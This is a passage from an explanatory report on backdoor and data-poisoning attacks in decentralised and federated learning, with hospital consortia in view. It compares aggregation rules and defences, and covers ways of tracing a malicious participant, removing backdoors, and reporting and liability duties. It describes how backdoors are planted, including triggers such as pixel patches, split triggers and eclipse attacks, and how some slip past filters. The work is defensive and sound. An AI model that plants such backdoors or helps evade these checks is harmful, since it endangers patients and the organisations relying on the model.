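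Ten participants, three of them malicious, trained for 20 rounds, each connected to all the others. Besides speech, the tasks were sorting Reddit post titles by point of view, detecting malware from a small computer's behaviour, and recognising hair colour in portraits, with sunglasses as the trigger. The table shows six of the nine combining rules that Feng and Stiller tested.

| Rule | Speech | Text | Malware | Portraits |
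|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 95.4% | 78.2% | 46.0% | 32.4% |
| Median | 87.5% | 78.2% | 36.4% | 45.8% |
| Krum | 0.5% | 78.6% | 7.7% | 2.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 28.2% | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| FLAME | 85.5% | 79.8% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| FLTrust | 1.5% | 73.7% | 25.9% | 32.7% |
| Average of all nine | 51.2% | 71.1% | 25.7% | 20.3% |

On speech, the attack succeeded more than 85% of the time under five of the rules and less than 2% of the time under four, so the headline figure of 51.2% doesn't describe any of them. The text results are harder to interpret because Feng and Stiller give no success rate for an unattacked model. The text task has only three labels, and the trigger is wording about sources, which might push even an unattacked model towards one of them. An old attack with a fixed trigger also did slightly better than CACTUS on text.

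In the test most relevant to a group of ten hospitals, with one malicious participant in ten, the attack's average success rate on speech was 1.1%. The test lasted only 20 rounds, though. With three attackers and plain averaging, the rate rose from 3.7% after five rounds to 95.4% after twenty, so a single attacker might need more rounds. The attack's success rate also fell, to 11.3%, when the participants' data differed strongly, but the model's ordinary accuracy then dropped from 96% to 65%, too low for the model to be useful.

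### The shape of the network

The two studies seem to disagree about which network shapes are more vulnerable. Bouchiha and colleagues compared six shapes using the sensor data and Neurotoxin. Without a defence, the attack's peak success rate was highest (97.8%) in a ring, where each participant has two neighbours, and lowest (65.3%) in a network of 50 participants with ten neighbours each. Feng and Stiller found the opposite tendency, with an average success rate of 15.2% in a ring and 51.2% when every participant was linked to all the others.

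The studies used different attacks and defences, but their different measures may explain much of the contradiction. In the first study's ring, a participant next to an attacker gives that attacker a quarter of the weight in its new model. With ten neighbours, it would give a twentieth. Bouchiha and colleagues report the effect on the worst-affected participant, which is therefore greater in a ring. Feng and Stiller report the average, which includes participants several links away, whom the backdoor reaches late and weakened. A hospital in a ring would be badly exposed if the attacker were a direct neighbour, but fairly safe if the attacker were on the far side.

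The network's shape also affects recovery. After the attack ended, several defences, including clipping, removed the backdoor from the ring within about 25 rounds, but not from networks with many shortcuts. Only ABALANCE and UBAR suppressed it in all six shapes, and this was one of the easier tests, with a light task and an attack that is not very stealthy.

### Defences that use the neighbours

Biswas and colleagues use the network for defence, since an attacker's model reaches several neighbours who can compare their findings. In their method, ARGUS, each participant searches every model it receives for a small patch that makes the model give one particular label. If it finds one, it asks the sender's other neighbours what they found. The neighbours all find similar patches if the backdoor is real, but patches that look random and unrelated if it is a false alarm, which usually comes from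 unusual local data. The participant rejects the model only if enough neighbours confirm the patch, and it permanently excludes a sender whose models keep failing.

In a test with two attackers among 16 participants, ARGUS reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 with mixed data from 72.4% to 1.7%. Accuracy was 53.3%, close to the 54.7% of an ideal defence that knows who the attackers are. With Multi-Krum, the attack's success rate was 15.1% and accuracy was 47.4%. When participants with very different data acted on their own suspicions alone, they rejected 82% of all updates, compared with 14% when they used confirmation from neighbours.

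ARGUS depends on honest participants to confirm each other's suspicions. When Biswas and colleagues placed two attackers side by side in a ring, the two honest participants next to them had nobody to confirm their suspicions, and the attack succeeded on their models 48.5% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7% for the others. Searching for triggers also made each round 3.7 to 9 times as long on the two datasets with the most labels. ARGUS looks for a compact patch, so it would suit triggers like the white square on a chest scan. Biswas and colleagues exclude semantic triggers such as an implant, and ARGUS would probably also miss a faint change that differs from image to image.

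In Pan and Tang's defence, an auditor checks a neighbour's model for a backdoor without searching for the trigger. The auditor feeds the model secret test inputs, such as random sequences of words. A clean model should have low confidence in any label for these inputs, so high confidence in one label may indicate a backdoor. The auditor also checks whether the model's answers change abruptly under small disturbances and whether a few neurons dominate its activity. Attackers can't easily train their models to pass because they don't know the test inputs.

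Four of the 20 participants in the experiments were auditors. Pan and Tang place auditors so that each of the other participants has one as a neighbour, and those participants give auditors most of the weight when they combine models. This saves computing time, but it gives four organisations far more influence than the rest, which restores some of the central control that participants wanted to avoid. Pan and Tang also assumed in the experiments that fewer than half of each auditor's neighbours were malicious. In one experiment, the model sorted sentences from medical abstracts into categories such as "methods" and "conclusions", so the result provides little evidence about diagnosis.

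### Swarm learning in medicine

The best-known medical version is swarm learning, which Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues introduced in 2021. They trained models to recognise COVID-19, tuberculosis, leukaemia and lung disease from gene activity in more than 16,400 blood samples and from more than 95,000 chest X-rays. The models did better than models trained at single sites. *SwarmMAP* applies the method to single-cell data. It uses three peers, which represent institutions and average their models at regular intervals.

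According to the primer, the members in swarm learning elect one of themselves to act as the server, and the choice changes during training. Swarm learning therefore isn't fully peer-to-peer in the sense of the update rule above. A blockchain, a shared record that no member can alter alone, handles the elections and the admission of new members. The elected leader can see all the updates, so much of the oversight remains. But a dishonest hospital will probably lead at some point. If ten hospitals take equal turns over 500 rounds, the dishonest one combines everyone's models in 50 of them.

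Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues list protection of models from attacks among the properties of their design, but later work gives reason to doubt this. *Swarm Learning* (2024), a survey, describes tests in which researchers planted pixel-pattern backdoors in models swarm-trained on digits and photographs. It also describes an attack that targets the members who contribute the most data. The attack combines a split trigger with an eclipse attack, which cuts a participant off from honest peers.

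Tests on medical data have used cruder attacks. In *SwarmShield*, Justine, Manamohan and colleagues (2026) propose a defence in which the leader groups the peers' models and excludes those that look unusual. They tested it against untargeted poisoning with three peers, one of them malicious. On skin images, the attacks did little damage even without the defence. On heart recordings, where the malicious peer swapped labels, accuracy was lower with the defence (2.0%) than without it (40.8%).

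With only two classes, random guessing would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 2% means the model had learned the swapped labels almost perfectly. Justine and colleagues explain that the filter missed the updates from mislabelled recordings because they look normal. That doesn't explain why the defence made the results so much worse. Perhaps it gave the malicious peer more weight than the honest ones, which is a real danger when a filter compares only three models.

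### Whom the participants still have to trust

Without a central server, no single operator can read every update, send out a doctored model or stop the project by failing. But each participant sends its whole local model to its neighbours, who can study it as a server's operator could. Secure aggregation could hide individual models from neighbours, but it would also prevent the comparisons that most of these defences need. Ten hospitals training this way would also end up with ten slightly different models, and would have to decide which to submit for regulatory approval.

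Ten hospitals could recover most of the lost oversight if each sent its model to all the others. Each hospital could then compare all ten models, including its own, as a server would, and use whichever filter it preferred. This takes 90 transmissions per round instead of the 20 needed with a server, which is not a problem for so few participants. A small consortium doesn't need the sparse networks in which filters fail most easily, though a system with thousands of devices does.

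The drawback is that every hospital can read every other hospital's model. University hospitals that already share patients and research might accept that. Competing banks have the strongest reasons to distrust a central operator, but without one they would be showing their models to rivals they also distrust. The two-server design described earlier would suit them better.

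## Identity checks, audits and responsibility among participants

A dishonest member whose updates look ordinary can get past any filter, with or without a central server. A consortium can rely less on filters if it checks who joins, keeps records of training, tests the model before release and plans what to do if someone finds a backdoor.

### Checking who joins

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* proposes an admission system, TBFL, that makes use of the fact that public authorities already license hospitals:

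1. A hospital shows its licence and accreditation to an issuer, such as a licensing board, a health ministry or the consortium's own governing body.
2. The issuer checks the documents and signs a digital credential with the hospital's account and an expiry date. It can revoke the credential later.
3. A registry on a blockchain checks the credential and authorises the account.
4. In every round, the hospital records a digest (a short fingerprint) of its update in the registry and sends the update itself to the server.
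5. The server averages only updates that match a digest from an authorised account.

The researchers split 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict deaths in hospital. From round 10, fake hospitals also took part, using real records with inverted labels. The table gives the model's AUC after 50 rounds. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Rule | Five fake hospitals | Ten fake hospitals |
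|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Plain averaging with TBFL | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The median and Krum failed once half of the participants were fake. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble each other, withstood this attack. But when five fake hospitals sent random numbers with individual variations, the model's AUC under FoolsGold fell to 0.464. TBFL rejected all 15,785 digests that fake hospitals tried to register during training, because its check doesn't depend on what an update contains.

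TBFL can't stop a genuine member with compromised data or staff. When the largest real hospital inverted its own labels, the average AUC fell from 0.872 to 0.746, and when the two largest did, it fell to 0.411. Combining TBFL with the median raised it to about 0.89, so the paper recommends using both. The paper tested only attacks that damage a model in general, so that advice doesn't carry over to backdoors. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, the median did no better than plain averaging against a fixed-pattern backdoor. TBFL also doesn't prevent a member from exaggerating its number of records to gain weight.

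The blockchain is optional. Its checks added about 1% to training time on a local test network. At the prices the paper assumes, a round with ten hospitals would cost about $28 on Ethereum's main network, or roughly $14,000 for 500 rounds. On a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, it would cost about $0.14 per round, or roughly $70 for 500. The paper acknowledges that ordinary digital certificates would exclude fake hospitals just as well, at negligible cost. Unlike certificates, the blockchain lets members see whom the server admitted without relying on the server operator's records. Ten hospitals that already trust one operator can probably use certificates instead.

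Wynn, Mollajafari and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain-Based AI Intelligent Systems in Healthcare*, combine identity checks with a filter that uses each participant's past behaviour. In one test under attack, the filter raised the model's F1-score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.78 to 0.91. This is weak evidence about backdoors because they would hardly affect an F1-score on ordinary cases. The dataset also had only 570 tumour samples.

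Banks may want to hide from each other which of them trained in a given round. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) lets registered members take part anonymously while two servers check the size of each hidden update. If a member exceeds the limit or submits twice in one round, a committee can link the fault to that member's earlier faults without learning its name. A second committee can help reveal the member's identity only after an agreed number of faults, which protects a bank that breaks the limit once by accident. However, an attacker who sends one update of permitted size per round never commits a fault. The threat model also excludes fake registrations, so someone still has to check each bank when it enrols.

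### Keeping evidence during training

*Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* argues that any useful response to an incident depends on independently verifiable evidence of who acted, what changed and when. Signatures provide some of this evidence, because they keep outsiders from posing as a hospital and make it hard for a hospital to deny an update it sent. They do little against an intruder who controls the hospital's training computer, because the intruder can probably use the hospital's signing key too.

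Provenance records document where each scan came from, who labelled it and who changed it later. They are a good defence against a technician with access to the archive. If the scanner computes a digest of each scan when it is taken, the hospital can later detect an added white square. A history of label changes could also show that one employee had relabelled 300 scans. Neither record helps if the label was wrong from the start, or if fake patients actually visited the hospital. Abtahi and colleagues note that medical archives often lack provenance tracking.

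Attestation can help against an intruder who tampers with a hospital's training software. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) explains that the signed statement in an attestation can cover a program's results as well as its code. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to participants' computers in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, with a system called Sentinel. During training, protected hardware records which steps the program runs and how it uses the data, settings and gradients. The hardware signs this record together with a number the server issued for that round, so the participant can't reuse an old record. The server accepts the update only if the record matches a normal training run.

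In eight backdoor tests with 100 participants, the attack success rate was 0% with Sentinel and between 8% and 71% with plain averaging. Training on Raspberry Pi computers took about 9% to 20% longer with Sentinel. The attacks redirected the program or replaced the update, which Sentinel specifically monitors, so the 0% rate does not show that it would stop other kinds of attack. Sentinel checks for changes to the dataset only after the program has loaded it, so it would not detect data that a technician altered the day before. Zhang and colleagues also do not claim a full defence against physical attacks. Sentinel therefore suits a hospital worried about remote intruders better than a consortium that suspects one of its hospitals, because that hospital owns the machines on which Sentinel runs.

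A shared log can record digests of each round's model and updates. Members can use it to check that the server sent them all the same model, but they need the updates themselves to check the average. With only ten members, each could keep a copy of the log instead of using a blockchain.

Digests reveal almost nothing about patients, but they aren't enough to trace an attack. As a compromise, each hospital could store its own updates in encrypted form and hand them over only after an incident. The digests would then show whether it had handed over the originals. A dishonest hospital could claim to have lost its files, so the members would need to agree in advance how to handle such a claim.

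### Testing the model before release

Each hospital can test the shared model on its own patients' data without sending that data elsewhere. In *BaFFLe* (2020), selected participants do this in every round and report suspicious changes in the model's predictions. These tests are most useful if hospitals examine small groups of patients separately, such as those with a certain implant, but a hospital can test only the groups it treats.

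Members can also examine each other's local models. In *CrowdGuard* (2022), they do this inside protected hardware, which keeps the models confidential, and then vote on whether each model looks suspicious based on changes in its internal layers. Testing a model only on validation data could miss a careful attacker's work, according to *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025).

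Another option is to search the finished model for triggers, as ARGUS does with neighbours' models during training. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, tested many such methods. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), these methods performed acceptably in more than half of the test rounds. In two rounds on object detection, a Purdue team reached AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93 at telling backdoored models from clean ones.

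A trigger search needs only the model and some representative scans, so it works even if secure aggregation hides every update. The report warns that the search takes a lot of computation and can struggle when several triggers lead to the same label or when a trigger looks like ordinary data. A split trigger whose pieces each partly work could therefore be hard to find, as could an implant used as a trigger.

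Methods that inspect training data are less suited to federated learning. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a tool, tested partly on chest X-rays, that needs the full training set, which no one in a federation has. An honest hospital might still be able to use such a tool on its own archive to check for tampering by a technician.

Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing the shared model with others, such as earlier versions, models from different suppliers or those of individual institutions. A hospital's own model would not have learned to react to a white square that another hospital used as a trigger. If the shared model labels a scan "healthy" and the local model labels it "diseased", a radiologist should review the scan. These comparisons could continue after the shared model's release and would not require anyone to know the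 trigger.

However, the paper marks all its proposed configurations as "unvalidated", and nobody has assessed their cost or clinical feasibility. If two models disagreed on 5% of ordinary scans, radiologists would have to resolve 50 cases in every 1,000. The comparison would also work worst at small hospitals, whose own models are least reliable. Earlier versions help little if the attacker took part from the first round.

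### Tracing the source

Suppose a radiologist finds a scan with a tumour and a white square that the shared model labelled "healthy". Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, developed a method, FLForensics, that uses a single such scan to look for the hospital responsible. The server must have stored the shared model and every update from some of the rounds. It then gives hospital $i$ a score:

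$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \alpha_t\,\nabla \ell(x, y^{*}; G^t)\cdot u_i^t$$

Here $\ell(x, y^*; G^t)$ is the model's error on scan $x$ in round $t$ if the correct label were "healthy", and $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of that error. The hospital's update is $u_i^t$, and $\alpha_t$ is the server's learning rate. A high score means the hospital's updates pushed the model towards labelling this scan "healthy".

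An honest screening clinic can also score highly, because most of its scans are healthy. The server therefore computes a second score, $s'_i$, on an input without the trigger, such as a random image. Suppose the attacker scores 3.0 on the marked scan and 0.5 on the random image, while the clinic scores 2.0 and 2.2. The ratio $s'_i/s_i$ is about 0.17 for the attacker and 1.1 for the clinic. Their combined ratio is (0.5 + 2.2)/(3.0 + 2.0) = 0.54, and the server accuses any participant whose ratio is at or below that, which here is only the attacker.

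In tests on five datasets with three attacks each, FLForensics classified at least 95% of participants correctly and accused at most 4% of the honest ones. Attackers could partly evade it by poisoning only some rounds. When they attacked each round with 20% probability, it missed 35% of them, but their backdoor worked only 20% of the time. The federations had 40 or 100 participants, so it is unclear how well the method would work with ten.

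Because the lowest ratio among the suspected groups can never exceed their combined ratio, this rule flags at least one participant as an attacker whenever the method finds a group with a positive average score, even if the model made an ordinary mistake. A consortium should therefore first use Jia and colleagues' separate check for whether an attack caused the error. With 50 errors of each kind, the check correctly identified 96% of those caused by an attack and 98% of the ordinary ones.

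Storing past models and updates is affordable. For a model with ten million parameters, the shared model and ten updates from every tenth round of a 500-round project would take about 22 gigabytes. Confidentiality is the bigger obstacle, because secure aggregation prevents the server from storing individual updates. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that methods for tracing poisoning in federated learning typically assume that someone kept such records.

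For language models, *FedAttr* (2026) is designed to work even with secure aggregation, by estimating each participant's contribution and combining the evidence from many rounds. It identifies participants that trained on watermarked documents, not those that planted a backdoor. *ProToken* (2026) attributes a language model's answers to the participants who shaped them. Its researchers planted backdoors in two participants' data so that they would know the correct attribution, and the method was right 98.62% of the time on average.

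All these methods identify a participant, but they can't show whether the backdoor came from a dishonest manager, a technician, an intruder or a contaminated public dataset. To find that out, investigators need the hospital's provenance records and access logs.

### Removing the backdoor

The hospitals should stop using the model as soon as they confirm the backdoor. They could return to an earlier version, but if the attacker took part in every round, any version produced since training began might be compromised. The most thorough remedy is to retrain from the start without the attacker.

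Researchers have looked for faster ways to recover a poisoned model. *FedRecover* (2022) uses stored models and updates to estimate how training would have gone without the attackers. Crab, from *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), stores selected information and rolls back to an earlier model. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, FAUN, with FedRecover, Crab and FedEraser. Its main test used 20 participants, six of them malicious, and images of handwritten digits with a small white square as the trigger.

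| Method | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.8% | 97.8% | – |
| FAUN | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 s |
| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 s |
| FedEraser | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 s |
| Crab | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 s |
| Full retraining | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 s |

FAUN averages each attacker's last ten updates and adjusts the result to do as much damage as possible on a small clean dataset. The server subtracts this adjusted update from the model for ten rounds while training continues with the honest participants, who then train for 40 more rounds. On CIFAR-10, FAUN reduced the attack success rate from 88.2% to 1.3%.

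These figures are for a server that has already identified every attacker, kept their updates and collected clean data. FAUN uses only recent updates, so it might work less well against a hospital that planted a backdoor early and then behaved normally. Much of the time saved comes from running 50 rounds instead of 200. For ten hospitals with a diagnostic model, full retraining seems worth the extra time.

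Even retraining may not fully remove a backdoor if the tracing missed some attackers. In one of the harder cases Jia and colleagues tested, they missed a tenth of the attackers, and retraining without the ones they caught lowered the attack success rate only from 17.4% to 5.6%. Hospitals will know the trigger by then, so they should test the new model with it.

### Telling regulators and patients

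The authority that hospitals must inform depends on what the attacker changed. Under the GDPR, unlawfully altering personal data counts as a breach. A hospital must generally report a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless a risk to people is unlikely. If the risk is high, the hospital must also tell patients. Doctoring archived scans fits this definition of a breach, but falsifying a model update may not.

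Medical device law is a better fit for harm caused by the model. In the European Union, a manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within ten if a patient died or unexpectedly became seriously worse. DORA requires banks to submit a first report on a major incident within 24 hours of discovering it.

Finding the affected patients could take much longer. The hospitals would need to know which version of the model processed each scan, then search the scans for the trigger or run them through a clean model. If they had used the backdoored version on 200,000 scans and the clean model gave a different result for 2% of them, radiologists would have 4,000 scans to review. If the backdoor is triggered by an implant, the affected patients would be easier to find if hospital records list who has that implant.

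### Who answers for the harm

Honest hospitals can miss a backdoor attack because they never see the other participants' data, but this doesn't settle who compensates a patient whose tumour the model fails to detect.

The GDPR partly determines who is liable when personal data is processed unlawfully. Organisations that jointly decide why and how to process personal data must agree on their duties. If several are responsible for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and that organisation can then recover the others' shares. A hospital escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. However, a misdiagnosis doesn't automatically involve a breach of data protection law.

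The European Union's new product liability directive, which expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, is more relevant to a faulty classifier. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless, and its liability isn't reduced if someone else's act contributed to the damage. The organisation that sells the classifier under its own name would therefore probably have to pay first, even if another member planted the backdoor. It could try to recover the money from that member, but would need evidence that secure aggregation may have made impossible to collect.

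A consortium agreement can set how the members share the cost, though it can't take away a patient's legal rights. It should name the organisation that releases the model and reports incidents, since the AI Act places most duties on whoever markets a high-risk system under its own name. It should also specify how long members must keep their updates and logs, who may inspect them and who can suspend the model.

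The hardest clause to write is the one that sets how much proof the consortium needs before it expels a member or makes it pay. A high score from a tracing method is a good reason to inspect a hospital's records, but it is not enough on its own to justify expulsion. It would be fairer to suspend the hospital's updates while an independent investigator examines its data and computers. If the investigator finds that the hospital was itself hacked, the members must still decide whether its security was poor enough to make it responsible.
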